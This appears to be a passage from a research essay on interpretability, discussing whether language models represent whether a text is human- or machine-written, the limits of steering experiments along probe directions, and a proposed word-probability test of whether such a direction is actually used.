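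According to GPT-4o, strengthening feature 3608 led Gemma to write more complicated sentences, feature 4645 led to more confident claims, and feature 8264 led to more repetition. These are plausible signs of machine writing. The results show that the directions can affect what Gemma writes, but not that Gemma normally estimates whether a text is machine-written and uses the estimate. A direction for long sentences would also change the output and separate human from machine texts, even if Gemma had no representation of the source.

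Some of the changes went beyond style. GPT-4o described feature 14953 as controlling formality, but with the feature at full strength, Gemma completed a sentence about the first person on the Moon with "an international organization that you should contact". Kuznetsov and colleagues note that this feature turned every response into legal advice. A strength of 4 adds four times the highest activation they had observed, so some of this may have happened because the model was pushed far outside its normal range. They don't report steering with random directions of the same size, or whether a detector scored the steered texts as more machine-like.

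A direction that classifies very well may still steer badly. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tests directions for telling whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct follows the system prompt or the user when their instructions conflict. The direction that separated the cases best, a difference of means, steered the model to follow the system prompt in only 15.6% of usable outputs. An average of several probe directions reached 53.0%. The automatic check scored another direction at 27.6% in one setting, but 98.3% of the outputs there were repetition loops. A study that steers with a source direction should therefore exclude broken outputs before measuring style.

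In the closest behavioural test for machine writing, *Atomic Literary Styling* (2025) identified 27,122 neurons whose activations distinguish literary from AI-generated text. Switching them off while the model wrote often improved the literary quality of its prose, so neurons that respond to a style when a model reads don't necessarily produce that style when it writes. The paper suggests that some of these neurons may encode constraints or corrections. The experiment didn't test whether the model uses an estimate of who wrote the text it is reading.

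No published experiment appears to have removed or steered a human-or-machine direction in a full-size model and measured whether the model uses it. Ackerman and Panickssery's self-recognition vector did change whether Llama claimed a text as its own, but the vector may represent the model's verdict rather than the text's source. So, as far as the published work shows, no one has tested whether the reader model uses the information that ordinary probes of human and machine text detect.

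### A test of use

A direct test could use the reason a text predictor might represent the source in the first place. Suppose machine texts use "showcase" once in 1,000 words and human texts once in 10,000. A model that gives a passage a 90% chance of being machine-written should assign "showcase" a probability of

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.0001 = 0.00091.

If an intervention lowers that chance to 50%, the word's probability should fall to 0.00055, and at 10% to 0.00019. The probability of a word that people and machines use equally often should stay the same. Researchers could replace the source component of a machine text's activations with the average for human texts on the same topic, then look for this pattern across many words.

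A change of the same size along a formality direction would help rule out a general shift in style. Words that distinguish human from machine texts of equal formality would be the most informative, because a change in formality alone shouldn't affect them.

If nothing changed, the researchers would need to check whether the intervention had worked at all. *Representation Without Control* (2026), which studies whether Gemma 3 4B bets differently after final losses than after losses that exist only on paper, offers a useful way to do this. Because steering had little effect on the bets, the study also asked the model to classify each situation directly, and steered it while it answered. For a source direction, the equivalent would be to ask the model whether a person or a machine wrote the passage. If steering changed that answer but not the predicted words, the direction would affect the model's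 explicit judgement but not its ordinary text prediction. If steering changed neither, the direction might be irrelevant to the model, or the intervention might be too weak.
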